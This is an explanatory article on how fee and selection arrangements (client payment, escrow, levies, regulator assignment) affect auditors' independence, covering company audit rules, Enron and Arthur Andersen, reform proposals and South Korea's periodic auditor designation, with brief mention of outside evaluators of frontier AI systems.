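# Auditor independence when the audited party pays: escrow and fee designs for third-party evaluators

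## Why it matters who pays an inspector

Auditor independence is an auditor's freedom to report what the audit found, whatever the audited organisation would prefer. The term comes from accounting, where an outside firm checks a company's financial statements for investors and lenders. Independence also matters wherever an outsider inspects an organisation on behalf of people who cannot do so themselves, whether the subject is factory emissions, the safety of a bond or, more recently, a frontier AI system (one of the most capable models of its day). Outside bodies that test AI models or review their developers' safety practices are usually called evaluators. In most of these fields, the organisation under inspection, the "audited party", pays for the inspection. This gives the inspector an incentive to be lenient, which various fee arrangements are designed to weaken.

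### Why the audited party pays

A company that wants to sell shares has an incentive to make its accounts look better than they are, and investors know it. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez (2019), in *Addressing the Auditor Independence Puzzle*, treat the audit as a solution to this problem, because a company that submits to a credible outside check can raise money more cheaply. That is why audits are older than the laws that require them. Medieval merchant guilds had forerunners of the audit, and Britain and the United States had an auditing profession by the late 19th century. Some companies that aren't legally required to have an audit still buy one because a lender wants it.

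Governments also turn to private inspectors because they often lack the staff or knowledge to inspect for themselves. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014) finds reliable private certification in fire safety and kosher food, two fields where political opposition and tight budgets had hindered public regulators. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark propose a similar system for AI, in which governments would license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them.

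Somebody has to pay for all this, and the audited party is the obvious candidate, since it gets the cheaper capital or the permission to operate. There is a better argument too. The Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities' *Report, Conclusions, and Recommendations* (1978), the work of an American inquiry often known as the Cohen Commission, points out that badly kept books take longer to audit and so cost more. A company that pays for its own audit therefore has a reason to keep better books. The report also concedes that total independence is a practical impossibility for an auditor "selected and paid by someone affected by his work". (The accountants' own professional institute appointed the commission and was its main funder, so the commission had a touch of the problem it was studying.)

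Four decades later, the profession's position had changed little. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a global code of ethics for the profession. Its *Proposed Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2020) accepts that risk is inherent whenever the party being examined pays the examiner directly, but treats changing that business model as beyond the board's mandate.

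### The channels of pressure

An audited party usually chooses its inspector as well as paying the bill, and the choice probably gives it more influence than the payment. A reputation for strictness seems to lose an inspector business. Colorado State University's *Auditors' leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests* describes a study by Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe of adverse internal control opinions, in which an auditor formally reports that a company's internal checks on its accounting are inadequate. Issuing such opinions was associated with 2.8% lower growth in an audit firm's client list, and the firms that issued them took in 4.2% less in audit fees than their more lenient competitors. These are correlations, and strict firms may differ from lenient ones in other ways. But strict firms that later issued fewer adverse opinions regained some of the lost growth, as one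 would expect if prospective clients were paying attention to auditors' records.

A client can decline to rehire its inspector. *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market* finds that Californian motorists were 30% more likely to return to a garage where their car had passed its emissions test than to one where it had failed. Companies switch much less often, with only about 5% changing auditor in a given year, according to Colorado State University. But the threat of leaving can influence an auditor even if the client never acts on it, and the pressure can reach individual auditors even when their firm keeps the client. Bakke and Rowe (2026) report in *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners* that American audit firms are more likely to reassign partners who issue an adverse internal control opinion. Those partners tend to end up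 with lower fees and less prestigious clients, and the effect is stronger when the opinion concerned an economically important client.

We can call the power to choose, renew and dismiss an inspector "selection power." It differs from the duty to pay, and much of the argument about fee design depends on keeping the two separate.

Bargaining down the fee may also lead to a less thorough inspection, even if the client never asks for anything improper. The Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities concluded from its research that time pressure, caused by unduly low fees and arbitrary deadlines, was the most significant cause of substandard audit work. IESBA notes that an unpaid audit creates no self-interest threat to independence but may still endanger competence and care.

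The client can also withhold payment. IESBA's final rules, *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), state a general expectation that the auditor will collect overdue fees before issuing its report. They warn that a large sum left unpaid for a long time may amount to a loan to the client, which would give the auditor a creditor's interest in the client's survival.

A contingent fee, whose payment or size depends on what the inspector concludes, gives the inspector an even more direct incentive to reach a particular conclusion. IESBA forbids contingent fees for audits, including fees that pass through an intermediary. Holding a result-dependent fee in escrow does not make it safe.

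Many inspectors also sell the audited party other services, such as tax advice or consulting, and may fear losing that work more than losing the inspection. In 1978, the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities found no sign that other services had actually impaired auditors' independence, although a significant minority of the people who rely on accounts believed that they had.

Finally, an inspector depends on the audited party for documents, explanations and staff time, so a client can make an inspection slow or shallow without touching the fee. In one small example from the commission's report, a company's management refuses to let the outgoing auditor talk to the incoming one, and the commission advises the incoming auditor to turn the job down. Fee design largely can't solve the problem of access, which may matter most for evaluators of AI models, since the models are commonly kept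 on the developer's own computers.

### DeAngelo's argument

The standard account of why dismissal is such an effective threat comes from the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo. Her 1981 paper, *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, starts from the cost of a first audit. Simunic and Stein (1986) set out the steps of the argument in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. A first audit costs more than later ones because the new auditor has to learn the client's systems. Firms competing for a new client bid below cost for the first year ("low-balling") and count on earning the money back later, when the winner's head start lets it charge more than its costs without losing the client to a newcomer. Economists call these later margins quasi-rents. In a competitive market they only repay the first-year loss, though they look like excess profit.

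In an illustrative case, a client's first audit costs the auditor $1.2 million to carry out, each later audit costs $1 million, and changing auditors costs the client $20,000 in disruption. With interest at 10%, competition pushes the opening bid down to $1 million, a loss of $200,000. From the second year on, the auditor can charge $1.02 million, because a rival's opening bid plus the disruption would cost the client the same amount. The resulting profit of $20,000 a year, continued indefinitely, is worth $200,000 at 10%, which equals the opening loss. Both parties know that the auditor will never recover that loss if the client leaves after the first year.

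A second paper, DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), develops the other half of the argument. An auditor whom the world catches cheating for one client may lose the rest, so the quasi-rents from all the other clients act as a bond for good behaviour, and large firms have posted a larger bond. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez put the two halves into one inequality. A purely self-interested auditor gives in to a client when

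*q* > *p* × *Q*

where *q* is the quasi-rent from that client, *p* is the probability that a scandal follows, and *Q* is the sum of the quasi-rents from all the auditor's other clients. An auditor with a single client has a *Q* of zero and nothing in this formula to hold it back.

The model depends on a significant learning curve in auditing, which Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated. It also does not easily explain why Arthur Andersen, which had some 2,300 audit clients to lose, approved Enron's accounts. One possible explanation is that a large audit firm does not make decisions as a single body. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, found that no client made up as much as 0.2% of the business of any of the five largest American audit firms, measured by the sales of the companies they audited, while the average client made up about 8% of the business of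 the local office that signed its audit report. If dependence on fees makes auditors lenient, the leniency should show up in those local offices.

A study of 6,747 American companies and 499 local audit offices in 1996 found that auditors were, if anything, stricter with their most important clients. Among the 2,439 companies in possible financial distress, those that mattered most to their local office were more likely to get a going-concern report, a public warning that the company may not survive the year. The study's explanation is that a failed audit of a big client brings bigger lawsuits and worse publicity, so the auditor has more to lose from leniency as well as more to gain. This is serious evidence against the view that a valuable client always buys leniency. It is weaker evidence that client payment does no harm, because the study compared large clients with small ones, who also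 pay their auditors, and so could not detect leniency that all clients received equally.

If shareholders really chose the auditor, the quasi-rent would work in their favour, because an auditor who colluded with managers would risk losing it. In practice, Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez observe, shareholders at best ratify a choice that management or a board committee has already made. The problem for fee design is therefore the audited party's power to take that future profit away.

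### The inequality in numbers

The same reasoning extends to any inspector, with the unpaid fee added. Shading a report (softening or leaving out an adverse finding) pays when the income an inspector can expect to lose by honesty exceeds the penalty it can expect for shading:

(added chance of dismissal × future profit) + (added chance of non-payment × fee owed) > chance of exposure × penalty

In an example with invented figures, an inspector expects $1 million in future profit from a client that still owes it $300,000. An adverse report would raise the chance of dismissal by 40 percentage points, an expected loss of $400,000, and the chance of never collecting the fee by 30 points, an expected loss of $90,000. Reporting honestly therefore costs the inspector $490,000 on average. Shading the report carries a 5% chance of exposure, with a $5 million penalty, so it costs $250,000 on average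 and leaves the inspector better off than honesty would.

| Arrangement | Cost of honesty | Expected penalty for shading | More profitable course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client selects the inspector and pays it directly | $490,000 | $250,000 | Shading |
| Client selects; fee sits in escrow | $400,000 | $250,000 | Shading |
| Someone else selects; client pays directly | $90,000 | $250,000 | Honesty |
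| Someone else selects; fee sits in escrow | $0 | $250,000 | Honesty |

Escrow secures the fee, so an honest report costs the auditor $90,000 less, but that is not enough. Taking away the client's power to choose the auditor removes the other $400,000. The Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities reached the same view in 1978. It said a proposal to pay auditors from a common fund "misses the real issue", because managers could still threaten to change auditors.

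On these figures, with a 5% chance of exposure, changing who selects the inspector is enough to make honesty the better course, so escrow looks almost redundant. If the chance were 1%, the expected penalty would fall to $50,000, less than the $90,000 fee the client could withhold, and even an inspector whom the client could not dismiss would gain by being dishonest. Escrow is therefore useful where checking is weak. Checking can also be enough without any other change. If the client still selects and pays the inspector, honesty is the better course when the chance of exposure is above 9.8%, and putting the fee in escrow lowers that threshold to 8%.

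These calculations leave out conscience and professional pride, which keep many inspectors honest even when honesty loses them money. They also assume that whoever takes over choosing the inspector does not mind bad news. A ministry that wants a project to go ahead may drop a strict inspector as readily as the developer would.

### The parts of a fee design

With an escrow account, the audited party deposits money in advance with a third party, which pays the inspector under fixed rules. Two of those rules matter most. The replenishment rule determines when the audited party must top up a falling balance, by how much, and what happens if it does not. Without a consequence for non-payment, the audited party can cut off an inspection's funding halfway through. The credit-back rule determines whether unspent money goes back to the audited party, carries forward or counts against its next payment.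 A refund is fair to the audited party, but it also rewards that party for a short inspection.

A central pool is a fund that pays many inspectors, so that no inspector's fee comes from one identifiable audited party. Researchers tested such a pool, together with random assignment of auditors, on factories in Gujarat, India. A levy is a compulsory charge on a whole industry, used to fund a supervisor or an inspection scheme. Companies owe it whether or not anyone inspects them that year, so no single company can cut off the money by objecting to a report.

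Arrangements under the same label can vary in who chooses the inspector, who sets the fee, who holds the money, when it is paid, and who checks the work. Two escrow accounts can therefore differ more from each other than either does from a levy. IESBA lists three of these matters among the factors that affect the threat from client-paid fees: who takes part in appointing the auditor, whether an independent body sets the fee, and whether one reviews the quality of the audit. Such a review can take the form of a back-check, in which a second body repeats the inspection and compares the results. It acts on the other side of the inequality by raising the chance of exposure.

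## Company audits: the client pays under fee rules

Company auditing has long had rules meant to keep auditors independent of the clients who pay them. Most of these rules still let the client pay, but restrict what it can pay for, how much, and on what terms. The main American rules followed the collapse of Enron, a Texas energy trader, in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the five largest audit firms in the world.

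### Enron and Arthur Andersen

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $1 million a week. The Los Angeles Times (2002) put the consulting work at $27 million, leaving about $25 million for the audit. In February 2001 Andersen discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. According to an internal e-mail described by CNN Money (2002), a primary consideration was that Enron's business could bring in $100 million.

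Andersen earned some of its income from partnerships that Enron used to keep debts and losses out of its accounts, and Andersen also had to audit those partnerships. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) describes an inquiry by Enron's own board, which put those fees at $5.7 million. The inquiry concluded that Andersen had failed to alert the board to weak controls over the deals. An Andersen managing partner dismissed it as "nothing more than a self-review". That criticism was fair, but it also applies to an auditor that checks deals it has advised on.

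None of this proves that the fees bought Andersen's approval. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times in January 2002 that there was too little information to judge. Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, but Enron was the largest client of Andersen's Houston office.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

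Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, whose main provisions on auditors are now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code (*Commerce and Trade*). At every listed company, the board's audit committee must appoint the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. Committee members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. The auditor reports to the committee, which settles any disagreement between the auditor and management over the accounts.

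The company still pays, but it must provide whatever funding the committee considers appropriate, so managers have no legal right to withhold money if an audit runs over budget. This is somewhat like a replenishment rule, except that there is no account to top up and the law does not require the company to pay in advance.

The act also bars auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems, valuations, outsourced internal auditing, management functions and legal services. Auditors may still sell tax advice if the audit committee approves it beforehand. The committee may approve small jobs late if they total no more than 5% of what the company pays its auditor that year and nobody recognised them as non-audit work at the outset.

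The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must step aside after five consecutive years. The firm can stay indefinitely, so rotation weakens a personal relationship but does not reduce the income the firm expects from the client. Under a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added in 2003, an audit firm loses its independence from a client if an audit partner earns compensation for selling that client other services.

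These changes moved the power to choose the auditor from managers to directors, who are still part of the audited company. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez cite research finding that audit committees often fail as monitors, largely because corporate insiders influence them. A committee is still better suited to hiring the auditor than the finance chief whose figures are being audited, but its members may dislike an adverse report on a company they help run.

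### The fee rules and their thresholds

The strictest rules apply to "public interest entities", a category that covers listed companies, banks and insurers. For these, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) acknowledges a risk of conflict in a system where "the auditee selects and pays the auditor". The regulation keeps that system but is meant to reduce the risk.

The EU and IESBA both ban contingent fees for audits outright. IESBA extends the ban to some other work for audit clients. For example, an auditor may not take a contingent fee for tax advice if the result depends on a judgement about a material figure in the accounts. Neither treats a fee as contingent if a court or public authority has set it. A regulator could therefore set fees that reward auditors for accuracy, which a client could not safely do.

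Limits on an audit firm's dependence on one client are set as a share of the firm's total fees. Under the IESBA code, if a public interest entity provides more than 15% of a firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues the second year's opinion. After five such years, the firm must give up the audit unless a regulator or professional body agrees that staying would serve the public interest, perhaps because no other firm could do the job. For other clients, the threshold is 30% over five years, and the remedy is an outside review; the firm does not have to give up the audit.

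The European Union also uses a 15% threshold, but measures it over three consecutive years. An auditor that exceeds it must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee, which considers whether a second firm should check the work. If the dependence continues, the committee decides whether the auditor can stay, for at most two more years. A committee inside the audited company therefore judges whether the auditor depends too heavily on that company's fees.

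Enron would not have reached a 15% threshold, because it provided about 0.6% of Andersen's revenue and would have provided only about 1% even at the hoped-for $100 million. IESBA recognises that a client can matter too much to a single office or partner, and suggests weakening the link between the partner's pay and that client's fees, but it sets no percentage limit at that level. The numerical limits mainly protect small audit firms from large clients, and they would be most relevant to a young field in which a few specialist inspectors serve a handful of companies.

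Caps on non-audit fees would have done more. Under the EU regulation, an auditor that has sold permitted extra services to a client for three years can charge no more for them in the following year than 70% of its average audit fee over those three years. With audit fees of €1 million, €1.1 million and €1.2 million, the average is €1.1 million and the cap is €770,000. Services required by law do not count. If Enron's audit fee had held steady at $25 million, the same formula would have allowed $17.5 million of other work, well below the $27 million it bought. The cap works alongside a list of banned services, which, as PANA's *Limit on audit firm fees according to EU Regulation No. 537/2014* (2026) explains, auditors may not supply at any price. (PANA is Poland's audit regulator.)

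A drawback of the cap is that a higher audit fee lets the auditor sell the client more consulting. IESBA has no such cap, but it requires auditors to set the audit fee without regard to other work they sell the client, except for genuine savings from already knowing the business. This rule is meant to deter firms from using cheap audits to win consulting contracts.

Disclosure relies on investors to notice a worrying pattern and then persuade the board to act. An SEC rule that took effect in February 2001 made most American public companies report on their auditor's non-audit services in the documents they send shareholders before the annual meeting. The IESBA code now requires the auditor to disclose its audit fees, its other fees and any dependence above 15% that has lasted two years if the client does not publish the figures.

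### Why an unpaid bill threatens independence

An auditor that is owed fees is one of its client's creditors, so a public warning about the client's finances may hasten a bankruptcy in which the auditor loses those fees.

SEC staff expect a company to settle old bills before the next audit begins. The SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017) normally lets the audit start anyway if the client has firmly committed to paying its old fees before the new report comes out, or has agreed to pay in instalments and seems likely to pay for the current audit on time. But if a debt has been outstanding for a long time and is large compared with the new fee, the auditor may appear to have a direct interest in the client's results.

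*Auditor Independence and Unpaid Fees*, by the Canadian law firm McLennan Ross, describes a British Columbia case in which an audit firm finished its reports although its client owed it significant fees. The province's disciplinary committee considered this unprofessional, even if the firm had taken steps to reduce the threat to its independence.

An audit firm in Alberta made the opposite choice. Its client had lost its listing on the Toronto Stock Exchange and needed several years of audited accounts to get it back. By spring 2014 the work was nearly complete, but the client owed about $163,000, and the firm would not sign without an arrangement for payment. The client broke off contact and complained to the provincial accountancy body, which charged the firm with withholding the accounts over fees. An expert for the prosecution argued that the firm should have finished, since only minor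 procedures remained. The tribunal cleared the firm and held that it was right not to sign while the debt was unresolved.

These rulings protect independence by stopping the report. That is tolerable when the audited party needs the report, as the Alberta company did. But an organisation that would rather have no report could use the same rule to suppress one by not paying.

Prepayment solves this problem because the client gives up the money before the auditor has found anything. But a client that pays the auditor directly in advance has little protection if the auditor then does poor work or none. With an escrow account, neither side has to trust the other with the money.

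Late payment of audit fees is still common enough to worry regulators. In a July 2025 review, the Accounting and Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in Hong Kong, identified at least ten listed companies that had not fully paid for their 2023 or 2024 audits (AFRC, 2025). Some companies paid up to nine months after the audit opinion, and one took 30 months. A debt that old can remain unpaid during the next audit, or even the two after that. The regulator asked audit committees to ensure that fees are paid on time and asked auditors to agree on payment terms that support their independence, but it did not require payment in advance.

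The same review found that 73% of auditor changes between 2020 and 2024 came with a lower fee. The regulator warned that underpaid auditors may test smaller samples or use less experienced staff. Escrow would not solve this problem, because the client could still deposit too low a fee.

### Do large fees make auditors lenient?

Researchers lacked the data to study this question on a large scale in the United States until the SEC's disclosure rule. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, examined 3,074 of the first company filings to include the fee figures. They measured discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that a company's ordinary business does not seem to explain and that managers may use to shift profit between years. Companies that bought relatively more non-audit services had larger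 discretionary accruals and more often just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. Higher audit fees were associated with the opposite pattern, perhaps because they paid for more work.

Two studies using other methods did not support this finding. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, adjusted the accruals for each company's financial performance and found no tendency for companies that bought a lot of non-audit services to inflate their profits. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, looked at going-concern warnings instead. Among 1,158 financially distressed companies, they found no link between the fees a company paid its auditor, for the audit or anything else, and its chance of receiving a warning. They concluded that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation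 outweighs what they could gain from leniency.

In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz found no consistent link between companies having to correct their published accounts and the fees they had paid their auditor for designing financial systems or for internal auditing, two of the services that Congress had banned. Corrections were more common among companies that paid their auditor for unspecified other services, and less common among those that bought tax advice from it.

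Other researchers have studied "abnormal" audit fees, the gap between what a company pays and what a statistical model predicts from its size, complexity and risk. In *Do Abnormally High Audit Fees Impair Audit Quality?*, Choi, Kim and Zang (2010) found that larger gaps went with larger discretionary accruals when fees were above the predicted level, but found no significant link when fees were below it. In contrast, *Abnormal Audit Fees and Restatements*, by Blankley, Hurtt and MacGregor (2012), reports that companies with higher abnormal fees were less likely to have to correct their accounts later.

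An unexpectedly high fee may pay for leniency or for extra hours on a difficult client, and fee data alone cannot easily separate the two. None of these studies assigned fees at random. As in Reynolds and Francis's study, every company also paid its own auditor, so leniency common to all the auditors would not show up.

The argument that reputation and liability keep auditors honest has some support, despite the collapse of Andersen, which stopped auditing public companies in 2002. One collapse cannot show how often fear of ruin keeps auditors honest, because the audits it kept honest attract no attention. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez doubt that investors reliably punish bad auditors, because individual shareholders have little reason to study an auditor's record and even professional investors may not understand an auditor's relationship with its client.

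### Proposals to change the payer

Joshua Ronen of New York University proposed that insurers should hire and pay auditors. The investment researcher Jack Ciesielski put the idea to the American audit regulator in 2012. He explained to Ho, in *Former SEC Chief Accountant*, that a company would insure its investors against losses from fraud in its accounts, and the insurer would choose an auditor to audit those accounts. Companies with more reliable reporting would pay lower premiums, and investors could see both the premium and the amount of cover.

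This plan gives the choice of auditor to the insurer, which loses money if the audit is too lenient. But the company still chooses its insurer, and might move to one whose auditors ask fewer questions, although that insurer would then be liable for what they missed. Insurers would also need to survive very large claims, since Enron's shareholders alone lost tens of billions of dollars.

Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, suggested in 2021 that audit fees should pass through the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, which already collects a levy from public companies. In Ho's account of the plan, shareholders would vote every five years on whether they wanted an independent audit. The audit committee would negotiate the fee without management and give the money to the PCAOB, which would pay the auditor. If an inspection found a very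 poor audit, the PCAOB could make the company change auditors.

Turner's plan is close to an escrow account run by a regulator. It would keep managers out of fee negotiations, and a lenient auditor would face a new risk of removal. But a strict auditor could still lose the client, because the audit committee would keep its role in hiring.

A more radical proposal followed Germany's Wirecard scandal. The payments company collapsed in 2020 after its auditor, EY, missed a €1.9 billion fraud. Dirk Beerbaum, a Deutsche Bank executive and academic, interviewed senior auditors about the case and concluded that companies should pay into a general audit fund. According to Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, the fund would both choose and pay the auditors. This would remove both of the client's main threats, but the auditors would then depend on whoever ran the fund. Interviews with auditors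 are also weak evidence for how the fund would work.

Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez would change who selects the auditor but not who pays. They propose that in companies with a controlling shareholder, an auditor should need a majority of the votes cast by the other shareholders. The controlling shareholder might cheat those shareholders, so they have good reason to want a strict auditor. The proposal would help less in companies with no controlling shareholder, where ownership is scattered and the pressure on auditors comes mainly from managers.

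Sines, a practitioner, makes a more modest suggestion in *The Auditor's Dilemma*, written for an accounting software company's blog. He recommends that the client place the whole audit fee, plus a contingency sum, in escrow with an independent third party before work begins. He once worked at a national firm that uncovered fake sales invoices at a client, which went bankrupt and left the firm with a large unpaid bill. Years later, his own small firm caught a charity's director misusing restricted funds. The charity dismissed the firm, which lost a significant part of its fee.

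The contingency sum matters because finding fraud makes an audit more expensive. The auditor may need lawyers, specialists and weeks of extra work, and if it cannot recover the cost, it has a financial reason not to investigate thoroughly. Someone other than the client would have to approve withdrawals from that sum, or the client could still refuse to fund the extra work. Sines does not discuss who would approve withdrawals or what would happen to leftover money. Escrow might have paid his firm for the charity audit, but it would not have stopped the charity from dismissing the firm.

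| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays the auditor | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current American rules | Audit committee | Company | Loss of future work; late payment |
| Financial statement insurance | Insurer | Insurer, from premiums | Company can change insurer |
| Payment through the regulator | Audit committee; regulator can order a change | Regulator, with the company's money | Loss of future work |
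| General audit fund | Fund | Fund | Influence over the fund |
| Vote by minority shareholders | Non-controlling shareholders | Company | Late payment |
| Private escrow | Company | Escrow holder | Loss of future work |

No major economy has made any of these five alternatives its general system. Sir John Kingman, who reviewed audit regulation for the British government in 2018, considered having an independent body appoint auditors. Board Agenda reports that he rejected so large a change because investors opposed it. He instead recommended that a new regulator be able to appoint an auditor in special cases, such as after a serious failure of audit quality or an unexpected split between a company and its auditor. A parliamentary committee suggested in 2019 that independent appointment could be a fallback if other reforms failed. By April 2024 the government had not created the new regulator.

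Elsewhere, rule-makers such as IESBA and the EU have worked within the existing system. The mixed evidence on fees probably makes caution easier, since shareholders would have to give up their vote on the auditor to fix a harm that researchers have had trouble measuring. A regulator that appointed auditors would also share the blame for the next major audit failure like Enron. South Korea has nevertheless given its regulator the power to assign auditors to listed companies, which still pay the fee.

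## South Korea: the regulator assigns the auditor and the company pays

A listed company in South Korea chooses its auditor for six years and must then accept one that the financial regulator assigns for the next three. The country adopted this system, called periodic designation, after a 2015 accounting scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering. The National Assembly revised the law on external audits in September 2017, and assignments began on a large scale with the audits for 2020.

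The Financial Services Commission (FSC), South Korea's financial regulator, likened the new law to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. According to the FSC's *Revision to the Act on External Audit of Stock Companies* (2017), the law moved the choice of auditor from managers to the company's audit committee or statutory auditor (an officer who oversees the directors). For three years in every nine, the regulator chooses the auditor instead. The three-year rule applies to all listed companies and to unlisted companies whose owners also manage them. A company is exempt if an official review of its accounts in the past six years found no wrongdoing.

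### From notice to contract

The Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), which inspects companies and audit firms, runs the assignment process each autumn. In 2026 about 2,700 companies had to send it data by 15 September, according to *금감원, 감사인 지정자료 제출 안내…2700여곳 대상* (2026), a report in the Korean business daily 이데일리. The FSS sorts audit firms into four groups by their number of accountants and their ability to pay damages, and reserves the biggest companies for the top group. Within those limits, a formula matches most companies with audit firms, and firms with more accountants receive more assignments.

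The FSS then tells each company which firm it intends to assign. Asia Business Daily's *FSS Issues Advance Notification of Auditor Designations to 1,230 Companies* describes the October 2025 round, which covered audits for 2026 and gave companies two weeks to respond. A company can object if independence rules bar the proposed firm from auditing it, for example because the firm sells it services that an auditor may not provide. It can also ask for the firm that audits its parent company, but it cannot object that the proposed firm is too strict. Once the FSS confirms the assignment, the company signs a contract with the auditor and pays the fee.

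Only 506 of those 1,230 companies came under the periodic rule. The regulator assigned auditors to the other 724 for specific reasons, such as a breach of reporting rules, a request from shareholders or an audit that took too few hours. In all of 2025, 1,971 companies had an assigned auditor, according to 박's *지난해 감사인 지정회사 1971곳…3년 연속 증가*. They included 475 companies preparing to list their shares and 381 that had not appointed an auditor. Of the 2,752 listed companies, 961, or about 35%, had an assigned auditor, whereas Asia Business Daily put the share above half in 2021.

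The law also bars a company from keeping its assigned auditor for the first year after the assignment ends, so the auditor cannot earn an immediate renewal by being lenient, and the company cannot dismiss it for being strict. In the earlier example of an inspector who stood to lose $490,000 by being honest, Korea's rule would remove most of the $400,000 in lost future business but none of the $90,000 in unpaid fees. A little of the $400,000 may remain because the audit firm can still hope to win the client back later or sell it consulting.

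Assignment may also make the previous auditor more careful, because by its sixth year it is about to lose the client whatever it reports, and a competitor will soon examine the same books.

### A fee with no rival bid

The company and its assigned auditor negotiate the fee themselves, and the auditor is in a strong position to ask for more. A company that thinks a quote is too high can normally get another one, but here only the assigned firm can supply the audit, and a listed company without audited accounts may lose its listing.

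Some increase in fees would be reasonable even if auditors never exploited that position. In the illustration of DeAngelo's argument, the first audit cost $1.2 million, later ones cost $1 million, and an auditor expecting to keep the client could open with a bid of $1 million. An assigned auditor has only three years to recover the extra first-year cost. At 10% interest, the present value of its costs over those years is about $2.94 million, which it can cover with three equal payments of about $1.07 million. Each payment is 7% more than the competitive opening bid, even though the auditor makes no extra profit and does no extra work.

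Actual fees rose by much more. The average audit fee at listed companies went from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million won in 2021 (roughly $110,000 to $250,000), according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment System*. Periodic designation was only one cause. The average includes companies that chose their own auditor, and the same law made auditing more expensive for everyone. Auditors now had to audit companies' internal accounting controls, which they had previously only reviewed. They also faced fines of up to five times their fee, and investors had eight years to sue for damages, up from three.

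The law also set standards for audit hours, with penalties for companies and audit firms that fall short. In 2020, assigned auditors worked more hours at listed companies than freely chosen auditors did and charged higher fees, so at least some of the extra money paid for extra work. But fees also depend on the hourly rate, which the standards leave to negotiation.

### Did the audits get better?

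Korean regulators assigned auditors to selected companies long before the 2017 law, usually because they thought those companies needed closer scrutiny. The evidence from this older system is contradictory. Between 1991 and 2000, companies had significantly lower discretionary accruals when they had an assigned auditor. Chung found in *Selective mandatory auditor rotation and audit quality* that after the legislature passed an earlier law on assignment, these accruals also fell at companies likely to be assigned an auditor. Chung took this as evidence for limiting how long an auditor can stay.

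*Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* found no such benefit. Assigned auditors did no better on discretionary accruals, and they did not work longer hours or issue more modified opinions, in which an auditor qualifies or withholds its approval of the accounts. Their clients were no less likely to meet or just beat profit benchmarks. These results count against the idea that auditors are lenient because clients select them, but they are not decisive, because the regulators had picked companies they were worried about. An assigned auditor could have improved a bad set of accounts and still left it looking no better than average.

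Periodic designation should allow a fairer comparison, since companies are assigned auditors whether or not anyone suspects them. But the FSS does not publish which companies are under the periodic rule, so researchers have to infer this from the law's criteria, and any mistakes tend to hide a real effect. Each assignment also brings in a new auditor, so an improvement might come from the change of auditor and have little to do with who chose the new one.

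In *Impact of Periodic Auditor Designation on Audit Quality*, Mun measured how closely companies' accounting adjustments matched the cash they received and paid, using 980 observations from Korea's main stock market in 2019 and 2020. Companies with assigned auditors differed significantly from other companies in a simple correlation, but not significantly after Mun controlled for other company characteristics. The sample covers only the first year of large-scale assignment, when the new auditors were still learning their clients' businesses.

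Kim and Kim reported a more favourable result in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* They found that periodic designation was associated with better reporting, as measured by earnings smoothing, the practice of reporting steadier profits than the business really produces. The result held when they used other measures of quality.

The Korean Accounting Association, an academic body, presented evidence that discretionary accruals had dropped sharply under periodic designation and that auditors were requiring more corrections to draft accounts before publication. In Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*, companies replied that assigned auditors might be insisting on the most conventional of several permitted treatments. They added that discretionary accruals are a statistical estimate and that extra corrections may reflect excessive caution.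 These objections are reasonable, but auditors who had stopped giving managers the benefit of the doubt would produce the same figures.

The association also found no difference in audit quality between companies that had chosen their own auditor for six years and those that had done so for nine, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*. If being chosen by the client steadily weakened an auditor's independence, audit quality should be lower in the nine-year group.

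The evidence that assigned auditors cost more is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they produce more reliable accounts. Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, would test reliability more directly than accruals do, but they take years to accumulate and depend on someone going back to look for errors.

### Companies' complaints and the regulator's concessions

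Companies complain that assigned auditors charge more, know less about their business and make unreasonable demands. Asia Business Daily's *93% of Companies Say "Three Major Accounting Regulations in the New External Audit Act Must Be Improved"* reports a survey in which 94.2% of companies said the rules had increased their economic burden. On audit quality, 62.2% saw no significant change and 10.5% thought it had declined. The survey asked about three rules together, including designation and the standards for audit hours, so it doesn't show how much of the burden came from designation. The companies surveyed also pay for the audits, which may have influenced their answers.

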